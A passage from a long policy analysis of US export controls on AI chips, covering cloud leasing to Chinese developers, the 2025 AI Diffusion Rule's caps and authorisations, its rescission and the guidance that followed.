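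The plan left out a large part of the overseas market. A Malaysian company renting out its own Nvidia chips had no duties under it. Nor would the Indonesian data centre that INF Tech used or Tencent's supplier in Japan have had any, unless they were American-owned branches or were reselling an American company's service.

Even where the proposal applied, a provider would not have needed the department's permission to serve a Chinese customer. The provider could have begun a large training run and filed its report up to 15 days later. Neither the customer's nationality nor its inability to buy the chips legally would have been a reason to refuse.

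Under the proposal, the Secretary of Commerce could have used "special measures" to block or restrict accounts, but only after finding that a particular foreign person, or a significant number of people in a foreign country, were using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity or supplying them for that purpose. Training a commercial chatbot to compete with American ones would not have met that standard. Each measure could have lasted up to a year unless renewed.

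Under the proposal, officials would still have learned which foreign developers were doing the largest training runs on American cloud services, and could have used the information to design a licence requirement. Providers also had good reason to comply. The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, and deliberate violations could lead to prison.

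### Objections and the fate of the proposal

The department estimated that compliance would cost the industry between about $271,000 and $171.7 million. The range was wide because the department did not know how many American companies resold cloud services, and its estimates of the number of companies affected ran from 25 to 1,837.

The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about the effects on businesses and users' privacy. ITIF, a Washington think tank, supported the aim of stopping malicious cyber activity in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), but considered the proposed measures ineffective. In 2021, commenters on an earlier notice had predicted that skilled hackers would evade identity checks and that foreign customers might move to non-American providers.

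The first of those predictions is more convincing for hackers than for AI developers. A hacker may need only a cheap account under a false name, while a company renting thousands of chips has to negotiate a contract and pay millions of dollars. The second is a bigger problem for AI controls, because Chinese developers could already choose among many providers in Europe and Asia.

Comments on the proposal closed on 29 April 2024. Digital Policy Alert's tracking page, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, lists no later step. The entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, describes it as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, removing the instruction to require training reports. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, so the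 Commerce Department could still finish the customer identification rules.

There is little sign that it intends to. A 2026 summary of the department's regulatory agenda by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg does not mention the proposal, although it covers only rules that affect international trade. BIS has since made KYC a condition for exporting certain chips to China. Under a rule published on 15 January (Federal Register, 2026), companies that receive the chips there must have "rigorous" KYC procedures to prevent unauthorised remote access. Because this is an export condition, it can bind foreign companies that the 2024 proposal would have left out.

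### The Remote Access Security Act of 2024

In April 2024 members of the House of Representatives introduced the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS clearer authority over rentals. The bill would have amended the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control remote access to an item as well as its export, reexport or in-country transfer. BIS could then have required licences for cloud access, although the bill did not itself impose any. The House passed it in September 2024, but the Senate did not vote on it before that Congress ended in January 2025. Supporters then introduced a new bill, which the House passed in January 2026.

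## The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 and what it would have done about leasing

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule extended the licence requirement for the most powerful AI chips to every country, capped the computing power that most countries could import, and put the first export controls on AI models themselves. It would have limited leasing mostly by reducing the supply of chips in countries such as Malaysia, and by restricting the use of rented chips to train the largest models. It did not ban renting chips to Chinese companies. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, and BIS dropped the rule shortly before then.

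### Aims of the rule

In the introduction to its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited government assessments that advanced models could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction and could support cyberattacks, military intelligence and mass surveillance. It also expected these models to improve access to health care and education if vetted organisations ran them securely. BIS therefore tried to control where chips and models went without keeping them all in the United States.

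Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) identifies two strategic aims behind the rule. One was to keep the training of the largest models in the United States and trusted partner countries. The other was to make the rest of the world dependent on American AI infrastructure before China could produce enough chips to offer an alternative. Barath Harithas, in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, adds a practical reason: BIS could not police every data centre, so it tried to reduce the number of surplus chips that might reach China.

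### Three groups of countries

The worldwide licence requirement applied to the class of chips that the October 2023 rule controlled most tightly, which includes the A100, H100 and B200. Gaming chips were exempt outside the arms-embargoed countries. The regulatory text, reproduced in AGORA as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), divides the world into three groups, which commentators usually call Tiers 1, 2 and 3.

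The United States and 18 allies had the easiest access to chips. The allies were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and 11 other European countries. A company could receive unlimited chips in this group without a licence if it and its ultimate parent were both headquartered there and it signed a single certificate promising to follow certain restrictions on how the chips were used.

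China, the other Country Group D:5 countries and Macau stayed under a presumption of denial, as did companies headquartered in any of them, wherever they operated.

Every other country was in a middle group, which included India, Israel, Malaysia, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates. Buyers there needed a licence unless they qualified for an exception or a special authorisation. This was a large change for Malaysia and Singapore, where ordinary buyers had not needed a licence. Buyers in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia had needed one for any quantity since 2023, so the new exception for small orders loosened the rules for them.

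### The country caps and the exception for small orders

For each country in the middle group, BIS would presume approval of licence applications until the chips it had licensed since the start of 2025 reached a total of 790 million TPP. It would then refuse further applications until the end of 2027. At 15,832 TPP for each H100, the cap works out as follows:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s

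The cap was the same for large and small countries. A government that gave the United States security assurances could raise its country's cap by up to 100%.

Small orders were exempt from both the licence requirement and the cap. A company in the allied or middle group could receive up to 26.9 million TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s, after certifying that it had not used up its allowance. The seller had to send BIS a copy of the certificate. This annual limit applied to the ultimate parent company, so a buyer could not multiply its allowance by creating subsidiaries.

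BIS also set separate, larger limits for some authorised data-centre operators. The table converts the main limits into numbers of chips.

| Limit | Million TPP | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per company per year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 750 |
| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790 | 49,900 | 21,900 |
| Country cap with government assurances | 1,580 | 99,800 | 43,900 |
| Operator with a national authorisation, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 44,000 |
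| Operator with a national authorisation, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 118,700 |
| Operator with a national authorisation, 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 140,700 |

### Authorisations for trusted operators

The rule created two kinds of validated end user authorisation for data-centre operators. A validated end user is a company BIS has vetted in advance so that it can receive chips without a licence for each shipment.

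A company headquartered in the allied group could apply for a universal authorisation and use it to build data centres anywhere except the arms-embargoed countries. It could keep no more than 25% of its AI computing power outside the allied group, and no more than 7% in any single country there. An American company also had to keep at least half its computing power in the United States.

A national authorisation covered data centres in one country. Companies from the middle group could apply for one too, but approval also depended on an arrangement between the company's government and the United States. Each holder had its own allocation, which rose every quarter until 2027. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips sent to either kind of authorised operator did not count towards the country cap.

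Both kinds of operator had to run data centres that complied with FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud security, and an independent assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows, and each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion-detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to vet staff with access to the site and exclude anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, armed forces or intelligence services.

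An operator also had to be free of Chinese ownership, control or influence, disclose almost any stake a Chinese company held in it, and report joint ventures with Chinese companies. It had to stop depending on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips and networking equipment.

To discourage smuggling, operators had to send BIS an inventory of their chips twice a year and allow it to inspect their records and sites. Applicants for a national authorisation had to explain how they would prove that the chips had not left the country. BIS suggested measuring how long a signal took to travel between the chips and secure servers nearby, since a long delay could mean that someone had moved the chips.

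### The control on model weights

The rule created a new control number, 4E091, for the weights of the most powerful closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights). Someone who has a copy of a model's weights can run the model without repeating the training, so stealing weights is a substitute for stealing chips.

The control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. CSIS estimates that GPT-4 and other leading models of its generation used roughly a tenth of that. The threshold could also rise, because BIS exempted any model trained with less computing than a developer would need to match the best published model. Publication of a sufficiently powerful open model would therefore exempt closed models of similar ability.

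Exporting controlled weights to any country required a licence, and BIS would presume denial if the recipient was headquartered outside the allied group. Companies from the allied group could use an exception to keep their weights in secure data centres elsewhere, though not in China or other arms-embargoed countries.

BIS also claimed jurisdiction over some models trained abroad. Under a new version of the foreign direct product rule, a controlled model trained in a Malaysian data centre, for example, would be subject to the EAR if the advanced AI chips there were, even if a Chinese company had designed the model and supplied all the data. In its 2009 opinion, BIS had treated the results of rented computing as the customer's business, but the new rule would control the most valuable result, the model.

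### How the rule would have affected leasing

BIS still regarded renting out computing power as a service outside the EAR. The rule therefore affected leases through its controls on the chips an operator needed to buy and the models its customers might train.

The caps would probably have had the largest effect. An H100 uses up to 700 watts. If the rest of the server and the cooling use another 700 watts per chip, the 49,900 H100s in a country's basic allocation would use about 70 megawatts. CSIS projected that Malaysia would have about 3,500 megawatts of data-centre capacity by 2027, nearly half of it suited to advanced AI chips, and that ByteDance alone would lease 628 megawatts. Even if the cap were doubled, ordinary licences would have supplied only a fraction of the chips needed to fill those data centres. The rest would have had to come from small orders or from authorised operators.

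The caps did not distinguish between Chinese customers and others, so a Malaysian bank and ByteDance would have competed for the same chips. Because each country had its own cap, a Chinese company could also have rented smaller clusters in several countries. The basic caps for the roughly 150 countries in the middle group added up to more than seven million H100s. Scattered clusters would have been better suited to work such as answering users' questions than to training one very large model, which requires chips that are close together.

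The new licence requirement would also have let BIS restrict leasing directly, by attaching remote-access conditions to the licences that buyers in Malaysia and Singapore would have needed for most large orders. But BIS did not commit to using these licences to prevent leasing to Chinese companies, and the rule contained no standard condition against it.

BIS set a standard condition for authorised operators. Without BIS's permission, they could not rent out chips to train a controlled model for a customer headquartered outside the allied group, or train such a model for anyone, even an American customer, in a data centre outside the group. They could fine-tune a controlled model if this took no more than 25% of the operations used in its original training.

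Operators in allied countries had to make a similar promise to receive chips without a licence. In a deal like Tencent's in Japan, a Japanese cloud company could have imported the 15,000 B200s without a licence or a cap and rented them to Tencent, but it would have needed BIS's permission to let Tencent train a controlled model on them. At their theoretical peak, 15,000 B200s can perform 10²⁶ 16-bit operations in a little over a month, so the restriction would have mattered in a contract lasting years.

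BIS also issued guidance for IaaS providers, whether or not they were authorised operators. It added a "red flag", a warning sign that exporters should investigate, for anyone renting out computing power to help train a controlled model for a customer headquartered outside the allied group. BIS warned that if the customer then exported the weights without a required licence, the provider might have aided and abetted a violation. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if so, apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one.

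This guidance applied wherever the chips were, including in American data centres, which the rest of the leasing provisions hardly touched. But it only covered a possible later violation, so the lease itself could go ahead. A Chinese customer that planned to leave its finished model in Malaysia and use it over the network would apparently have had a lawful answer to the provider's question.

### Did the rule make overseas leasing illegal?

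Accounts of the rule differ on whether it closed the remote-access gap. CSIS writes that it went beyond hardware "to close gaps in cloud computing access". Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, discussed the rule in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast recorded when it came out. He explained that Chinese companies could use chips in Malaysia remotely, then said, "This rule doesn't cover this issue."

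Heim's reading is closer to the rule's text. No provision defined renting a chip as an export or required a licence for a lease because the tenant was Chinese. Under the conditions for authorised operators, IaaS for inference, or running a finished model, was "not prohibited". BIS added that it would prohibit this only if the United States placed equivalent restrictions on computing at home. Training a model below the threshold was also allowed, unless it served a prohibited purpose such as weapons development. A Chinese company could therefore have lawfully rented H100s to train a model of GPT-4's size and then serve it to customers.

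A provider could still have broken the rules by training a controlled model in breach of its authorisation or certificate, violating a condition of its own licence, or knowingly helping a customer export controlled weights without permission. CSIS is right to the extent that these provisions covered the largest training runs, but Tan's description of "limited steps" on cloud access fits the rule as a whole better.

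Providers would have had difficulty applying even these limits. A customer can use the same cluster for training and inference, so the provider would have needed to know much about the customer's work. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) argued in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, that cloud providers would have to track what customers did on clusters of more than about 10,000 chips. They thought this made confidential computing, which hides a customer's work from the provider, effectively illegal at that scale. The rule contains no such ban, but a provider that could not see the work would have had to rely on the customer's word.

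### A Malaysian operator with a Chinese tenant

Suppose a Malaysian company wants to buy 20,000 H100s and lease them all to a technology company in Beijing. The cluster has an aggregate TPP of about 317 million. Under the 2023 rules, the Malaysian company could generally buy the chips without a licence and rent them out. Under the diffusion rule, it would have had several possible routes.

The exception for small orders would have allowed the company only 1,699 H100s a year, so assembling the cluster would have taken nearly 12 years. The company could have leased those 1,699 chips to the Beijing company, because the exception had no condition on renting. Even at their theoretical peak, the chips would have taken almost two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, so the Beijing company could have trained useful models on them but probably not a controlled one.

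An ordinary licence could have covered the whole cluster, which would have taken up 40% of Malaysia's cap. The operator would have had to submit a purchase order, and BIS would have presumed approval because the operator was Malaysian. BIS could still have asked who would use the chips, and then refused the application or approved it on condition that the Beijing company did not use them. If BIS had approved it without such a condition, the lease would have been lawful. The tenant would have needed a further licence to take a controlled model home to China, and BIS would have presumed denial.

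A national authorisation would have covered the cluster, which was only half the allocation for the first quarter of 2025. Malaysia would first have needed an arrangement with the United States. The operator would then have had to meet the security and ownership conditions and give BIS a list of current and potential customers, which would normally have included the Beijing company. The rule did not disqualify an operator for having a Chinese customer, but BIS would have examined whether Chinese interests could influence the operator, and its dependence on one Chinese tenant for all its revenue would have been an obvious concern.

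If BIS had granted the authorisation, the tenant could have used the cluster for inference and for training smaller models, but not for training a controlled model without BIS's permission. At their theoretical peak, the 20,000 H100s could reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days. Patel and colleagues say that an H100's real maximum is more than 25% below its advertised speed, so the training would take at least 78 days. A tenant with a five-year lease could easily have crossed the threshold, and the operator would have had to prevent this.

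The Malaysian company could not have applied for a universal authorisation, but it could have leased its building to an American cloud company that had one. To stay within the 7% limit, the American company would have needed AI computing power equal to at least 286,000 H100s worldwide, even if it had no other chips in Malaysia. It could then have rented the cluster to the Beijing company under the same restriction on training. Unlike the holder of a national authorisation, it would not have had to give BIS a regular list of its customers.

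CSIS expected many data-centre owners in countries like Malaysia to choose this last arrangement. They had borrowed heavily to build data centres with the dense power supply and liquid cooling that new Nvidia chips need, and could not afford to leave them empty while waiting for approval. The effect on Chinese tenants would have depended on whether American cloud companies wanted their business.

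### The case for the rule

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, Heim (2025) describes computing power as leverage the United States could use to shape the spread of AI. On the podcast, he argued that the rule might reduce the number of licences. For example, Microsoft had needed one for every shipment of chips to the Emirates, and a single universal authorisation could replace them all. BIS could then concentrate on the largest shipments and data centres.

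Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant who took part in the same discussion, emphasised that BIS had few enforcement staff and no baseline record of where the world's data centres and chips were. After the industry responded coolly to BIS's 2023 questions about building limits into the chips, he thought only a comprehensive scheme could provide such a record. The record would also have made leases easier to investigate, although it would not always have shown who was renting the chips.

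A worldwide rule also avoids pushing the problem from one country to the next. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out, the Biden administration extended controls to the Middle East and Central Asia in 2023, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. New controls there might move the smuggling to India or Latin America. Leasing can shift in the same way, since a tenant that loses access to chips in Malaysia can look for them in Brazil. The rule would have limited supply in both countries.

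### Criticisms of the design

Much of the criticism concerned relations with friendly countries. CSIS noted that the allied group left out Poland, the Baltic states, Portugal and Greece, and that Singapore and Switzerland were in the same group as Yemen. Harithas argued that countries with large AI plans would resent this treatment and could gradually build their own less advanced chips and systems to depend less on the United States, even if they did not turn to China.

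Defenders of the rule could reply that these countries had no good alternative to American chips. CSIS itself put Huawei one or two generations behind Nvidia. It cited a SemiAnalysis projection that China would produce 1.8 million of Huawei's leading AI chips by the end of 2025, while American companies would deploy 14.3 million AI chips in the United States alone. Harithas accepted that China could not fill the gap soon. He objected on longer-term grounds: Chinese chips might improve, and other countries would remember how the United States had treated them. Since the rule never took effect, nobody can tell how far these countries would have turned to Chinese chips.

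CSIS and SemiAnalysis also criticised the fixed caps. An allocation equivalent to 50,000 H100s would cover only about 22,000 B200s or 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300s. Patel and colleagues calculated that a single cluster of 13,000 GB300s, costing around $1 billion, could use up a country's whole cap. The cap would allow the same total computing power as chips improved, but that total would fall further behind what companies in the United States could build.

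The rule's designers partly intended this, because they wanted the largest clusters to stay in allied countries. But the allocation for a national authorisation was set to rise eightfold between early 2025 and 2027, and BIS planned to review the country caps for later years. An operator that could not get an authorisation would have had to rely on that review, or on its government securing a higher cap.

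Patel and colleagues called the rule regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon and Google. These companies already had most of their chips in the United States and allied countries, so the location limits would have barely affected them, while smaller foreign competitors faced caps and a demanding application process. Oracle was an exception among the large American providers. CSIS expected Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia to exceed the 7% limit, and the company campaigned publicly against the rule.

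Goodrich replied that well-funded foreign companies would still get authorisations. If a small national cloud company could not meet the security requirements, he doubted that it should be building an AI data centre. His answer is reasonable on security, but moving business to American companies would not by itself have stopped Chinese customers from using the chips. Dylan Patel said on the podcast that ByteDance was already a top customer of Oracle and Google. Still, more of the leases would have come from companies that the US government could regulate directly.

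The exception for small orders drew the opposite complaint, that it was too generous. Patel and colleagues warned that smugglers could keep buying small quantities through networks of shell companies, as they said Huawei had done with other equipment. Counting each company's purchases toward its ultimate parent's total would not have stopped this if nobody could identify the parent. The certificates would have given BIS a paper trail, but it would have consisted largely of the buyers' own statements.

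CSIS thought the control on weights might encourage developers to publish their models, because published weights needed no licence. A Chinese company could have trained a very large model abroad and avoided the export restriction by publishing the weights. But Harithas noted that a tenant cannot easily prove before training that it will publish the model, so a cautious provider might refuse to rent it the chips.

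The think tank CNAS (2025) endorsed the rule's main security aims but criticised its complexity, which had worried many partner countries. For each authorisation, operators had to meet 19 sets of requirements and get approval from four government departments. CNAS advised the government to match any revised version to what officials could enforce, and warned that even a short pause in controls could lead to stockpiling and smuggling.

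Harithas proposed keeping the rule's structure but adding an intermediate group, with higher caps and faster approvals for countries that improved their own export controls. He thought the Trump administration would more likely than not adopt and expand the rule, because the caps would be useful in negotiations with other governments.

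## The rescission of May 2025 and the guidance that replaced the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Harithas had expected the Trump administration to keep the country caps to use in negotiations, but the administration dropped them with the rest of the rule. BIS promised a replacement and published guidance on chips used to train AI models for Chinese companies. The guidance made overseas leases riskier for chip sellers and data-centre operators, but ordinary commercial leases remained lawful. The unenforced rule stayed in the regulations for another 18 months.

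### Reasons for dropping the rule

BIS gave two main reasons for the rescission in its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025). It said the rule would have held back American innovation by burdening companies with new requirements, and would have damaged relations with the dozens of countries in the middle group by reducing them to "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who heads BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. He said the administration would share American AI technology with "trusted foreign countries" and keep it from adversaries. BIS did not say which countries it trusted or when the replacement would come.

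American technology companies had campaigned against the rule for months. Before BIS published it, Oracle's executive vice president Ken Glueck (2025) predicted in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that it would be "one of the most destructive to ever hit the U.S. technology industry". PC Gamer's *Nvidia denounces Biden administration's 'rigged' and 'misguided' new AI chip export restrictions* reports that Nvidia's Ned Finkle called it a "sweeping overreach" that would weaken American competitiveness without reducing any threat.

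Both companies stood to lose business. Finkle's security claim is also hard to accept for leasing, because the caps would have sharply reduced the number of chips that operators in Malaysia could rent out. Other companies with data-centre projects in Malaysia, Brazil and India lobbied against the rule too, according to *Throwing Away the Toaster*, an article by the law firm Sheppard Mullin in the National Law Review.

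Allied countries whose buyers would have needed licences also objected, as did members of Congress, according to the law firm Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*. The middle group included Israel and many members of the European Union, and BIS had not given them a clear way to join the favoured group. It also included Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which both wanted to buy large numbers of American chips.

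### Dropping the rule without a replacement

The Sheppard Mullin article argues that BIS discarded the diffusion rule before it had a replacement, even though the rule still worked. It describes the loophole as reopened because, once BIS formally rescinded the rule, no export control would restrict IaaS, and companies that had lawfully obtained chips could rent them out for AI development in China.

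That somewhat overstates the change, since the rule would have restricted only the largest training runs. Losing the caps probably mattered more. Miller & Chevalier described the result as a return to where things stood in December 2024, before there were any caps.

BIS could have dropped the caps on friendly countries, which caused most of the diplomatic trouble, and kept the separate conditions on training models for Chinese customers while it worked on a replacement. Instead it dropped the whole rule, relied on older controls, and issued guidance on how they might apply to cloud providers.

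### Guidance on training models for Chinese companies

BIS published three guidance documents with the announcement. The most important for leasing was BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which BIS described as an update to its earlier advisory opinions. BIS had determined that access to advanced AI chips for training could help China and other D:5 countries with military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. It listed three activities that might need a licence:

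- supplying chips to anyone, including a foreign cloud provider, while knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau;
- making an in-country transfer of chips that a provider already has, while knowing that the recipient will use them for such training;
- as a US person, providing support or services while knowing that they may assist such training.

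In all three cases, the person also had to know that the model was for weapons of mass destruction, or for a military-intelligence use or user. Knowing that the customer was Chinese and would train a model was not enough.

In its press release, BIS mentioned both training and inference, but the policy statement covered only training. It did not apply to a company that rented chips to run a finished model, although the older controls on weapons and military intelligence still could.

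The second activity on the list raised a new legal question. BIS reminded providers that an in-country transfer includes a change in end use or end user. This could mean that a cloud provider makes a transfer when it puts chips it already owns to a new use, even if the machines stay where they are. BIS had not treated rentals this way in its earlier opinions. But it did not withdraw those opinions or say that every new tenant was a new end user. It also applied the idea only to the dangerous uses the guidance covered.

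### What a seller or provider had to know

The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2025) thought BIS was preparing to bring more cases based on awareness of a high probability, which counts as knowledge under the EAR. It also advised companies to read "for or on behalf of" a Chinese party as covering indirect arrangements, such as a contract through an intermediary.

Lawyers disagreed about how much the guidance changed. The Sheppard Mullin article describes it as restating existing controls, while Miller & Chevalier wrote that BIS "quietly expands" them. The policy statement did not add a licence requirement to the regulations, but in it BIS told providers that Chinese customers might be training models for military intelligence. Miller & Chevalier warned that BIS could cite this notice as evidence that a provider knew of a violation. Such a general warning would be weak evidence against a provider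 with an ordinary commercial tenant, but stronger if the tenant had known military contracts.

BIS also threatened to put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these uses, even if they had not broken the EAR. Being listed could be worse than a fine for a Malaysian cloud company that depends on Nvidia chips, because new chips would become very hard to get. A cautious operator therefore had reason to refuse some tenants that it could lawfully serve.

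### Warning signs for data-centre customers

The second document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), was mainly about smuggling and lists 11 red flags. Several are signs of a shell company, such as almost no online presence, a virtual office or an address close to that of a party on a US restricted list. Others concern buying patterns. For example, BIS told sellers to look carefully at customers that had never bought advanced AI chips before October 2022, or had bought many more since.

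Two red flags apply specifically to data centres. The first is a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it has ordered, which suggests that they may be going somewhere else. The second is a cloud provider that cannot confirm that its users are not headquartered in China. A provider with a Chinese tenant could never confirm this, so the second red flag applies to lawful renting as well as diversion.

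BIS recommended that sellers check when a new customer was incorporated, who owns it and whether the order fits its business. It also advised them to ask the data centre for a written statement that the end user was authorised to operate there, and to visit the site or have an independent auditor check the statement. As a best practice, BIS suggested that cloud providers promise not to give Chinese companies access to advanced chips for training.

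Data centres able to run 10 megawatts or more of servers with advanced chips deserved extra scrutiny. At about 1,400 watts per H100, with cooling, this is equivalent to:

10,000,000 ÷ 1,400 ≈ 7,100 H100s

These chips would have an aggregate TPP of about 113 million, more than nine times the threshold in the November 2026 rule. The two thresholds also have different effects. Under the guidance, the seller was expected to ask more questions about a larger data centre, but the centre's size did not create a licence requirement.

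The Sheppard Mullin article points out that this approach gave chip sellers much of the work the diffusion rule would have given cloud providers. Sellers are easier for BIS to reach, and they can refuse to ship. But an operator could answer accurately at the time of sale and sign a Chinese tenant a year later.

### Why an ordinary commercial lease remained lawful

Suppose in June 2025 the Malaysian company from the previous section orders its 20,000 H100s from a server maker in Taiwan. It tells the server maker that it will lease them all to a technology company in Beijing, which wants to train a model to answer customers' questions on a shopping website. The Beijing company is not on the Entity List, and nobody involved knows of any military work.

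The server maker can ship the chips without a licence. BIS is not enforcing the worldwide requirement, and the buyer's headquarters is in Malaysia. The server maker knows that the operator will provide chips for a Chinese company to train a model, but has no reason to think the model is for weapons or military intelligence, so the further condition in the policy statement is not met. For the same reason, the condition is not met for the operator when it gives the tenant access, or for any American engineer who works for the operator.

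The deal still raises a red flag, because the operator cannot say that its users are not Chinese. At about 28 megawatts, the cluster is also well above the threshold for extra scrutiny. The server maker should therefore ask about the tenant's business, check the answers and keep a record of them. If it finds nothing worrying, it can go ahead. The operator cannot truthfully make the promise about Chinese training that BIS suggested, but the EAR do not require it.

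The server maker would, however, need a licence if it learned that the tenant was developing the model for a Chinese military intelligence agency, even though the chips were still going to Malaysia. A harder case is a large Chinese technology company that sells mostly to consumers but also has a few contracts with the armed forces, because a model trained for one purpose can serve another. The EAR do not give a percentage for "high probability", so companies had to judge how much evidence met that standard.

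Lawyers writing after the November 2026 rule generally agreed that such leases had been lawful. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) states that US controls had not stopped data centres from giving remote access to users in places where shipping the chips would have needed a licence. BIS may have taken a stricter view of some past leases, since Morrison Foerster says the new rule included "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments.

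### Huawei chips as an alternative

BIS's third guidance document also made it risky for data-centre operators worried about US rules to buy Chinese chips instead. BIS said that the design or production of certain Huawei chips, including the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, had probably violated US export controls. General Prohibition 10 bars anyone, anywhere in the world, from knowingly buying, selling, financing, servicing or using an item involved in such a violation.

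Hughes Hubbard concluded that foreign data centres wanting to comply would have to stop using these chips unless they or their supplier had BIS's authorisation. The Sheppard Mullin article expected the guidance to discourage buyers in countries friendly to the United States from buying them, and to help American chip makers regain business lost to Huawei. So cloud companies in Southeast Asia still had good reason to buy Nvidia chips, and could still lease them to Chinese customers.

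### Agreements with Gulf states and the plan for Malaysia and Thailand

The administration began to negotiate with individual countries instead of setting up one worldwide system. The Sheppard Mullin article says the administration reportedly agreed to let Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates buy American AI chips during President Trump's visit to the Middle East in May 2025. Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded* reported that a replacement policy might become part of tariff negotiations.

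The October 2023 licence requirement for these two countries remained in force, so BIS could review shipments under the agreements and attach conditions to the licences, including limits on remote access by Chinese companies. This was more flexible than a fixed cap and allowed much larger sales to governments the administration favoured. Its main weakness was that each agreement covered only one country, so Chinese companies could lease chips elsewhere. In Malaysia, one of the most important markets for these companies, most buyers did not need a licence, so BIS could not impose licence conditions on them.

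In July 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had drafted a rule to restrict shipments of AI chips to Malaysia and Thailand because of concern about smuggling to China. A licence requirement there would also have let BIS ask who would rent the chips. The department did not issue the draft at the time, but BIS included both countries, along with Indonesia, Singapore and Brazil, when it extended the licence requirement in November 2026.

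BIS sent a broader replacement, a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation", to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a blog post. BIS had planned to repeal parts of the diffusion rule and set up a simpler system for exporting American AI technology. In June, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted that BIS still had not issued a replacement.

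### The headquarters test

Dropping the rule through a press release left doubt about the headquarters test. In 2023 BIS had put the test in section 744.23 of the EAR, which deals with end uses and end users. The diffusion rule moved the part covering the most powerful chips, such as the H100, to section 742.6 and merged it with the new worldwide licence requirement. The part covering weaker advanced chips stayed in section 744.23.

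When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement, exporters could reasonably ask whether the headquarters test for the most powerful chips still applied. If it did not, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia would have needed a licence for the weaker chips but not for H100s.

BIS rejected this reading on 31 May 2026, more than a year after the announcement. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that BIS was still enforcing the test for the most powerful chips. Tolomia (2026), writing for the news site Quartz, quotes a BIS spokesperson who said the requirements had "been in place since 2023".

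Critics blamed BIS for the confusion. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who works on technology policy, argued that non-enforcement had let Chinese subsidiaries abroad buy advanced chips without a licence. Tom's Hardware reported a claim that they had acquired hundreds of thousands of these chips. If that is right, Chinese companies bought some of their computing power in Southeast Asia rather than leasing it. On BIS's reading, the purchases needed licences all along, but the requirement would have done little to stop exporters who thought it had lapsed.

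Until further notice, BIS allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using and servicing chips they had already received, provided they otherwise complied with the EAR. The law firm Baker McKenzie pointed out that BIS had not defined "bona fide operator", which could cover several kinds of company. It also noted that BIS had not settled whether a company could have more than one "ultimate parent", a question that matters for joint ventures.

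Under the 2023 version of the test, an exporter needed a licence only if it knew that the buyer was Chinese-owned. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* explains that section 742.6 has no such condition, so an exporter could break the rule without knowing who owned the buyer. Baker McKenzie instead described the result as a return to the 2023 end-user control, but BIS's text supports Hogan Lovells because it cites section 742.6 as the basis for the requirement. Moving the test made ownership checks more important for sellers, but only when the Chinese company was buying the chips.

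### Was the diffusion rule still law?

In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, to examine how BIS had dropped the rule. Under the Congressional Review Act, an agency must send a new rule to both houses of Congress and the head of the GAO before it can take effect. Congress then has 60 days to reject it through special procedures. BIS had not sent its announcement to Congress or the GAO.

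The Commerce Department argued that it did not have to, because the press release was only the first step towards repealing the diffusion rule and told the public how BIS would use its enforcement discretion. BIS wrote in the web version of the release that it had announced a rescission, but in the PDF that it had initiated one.

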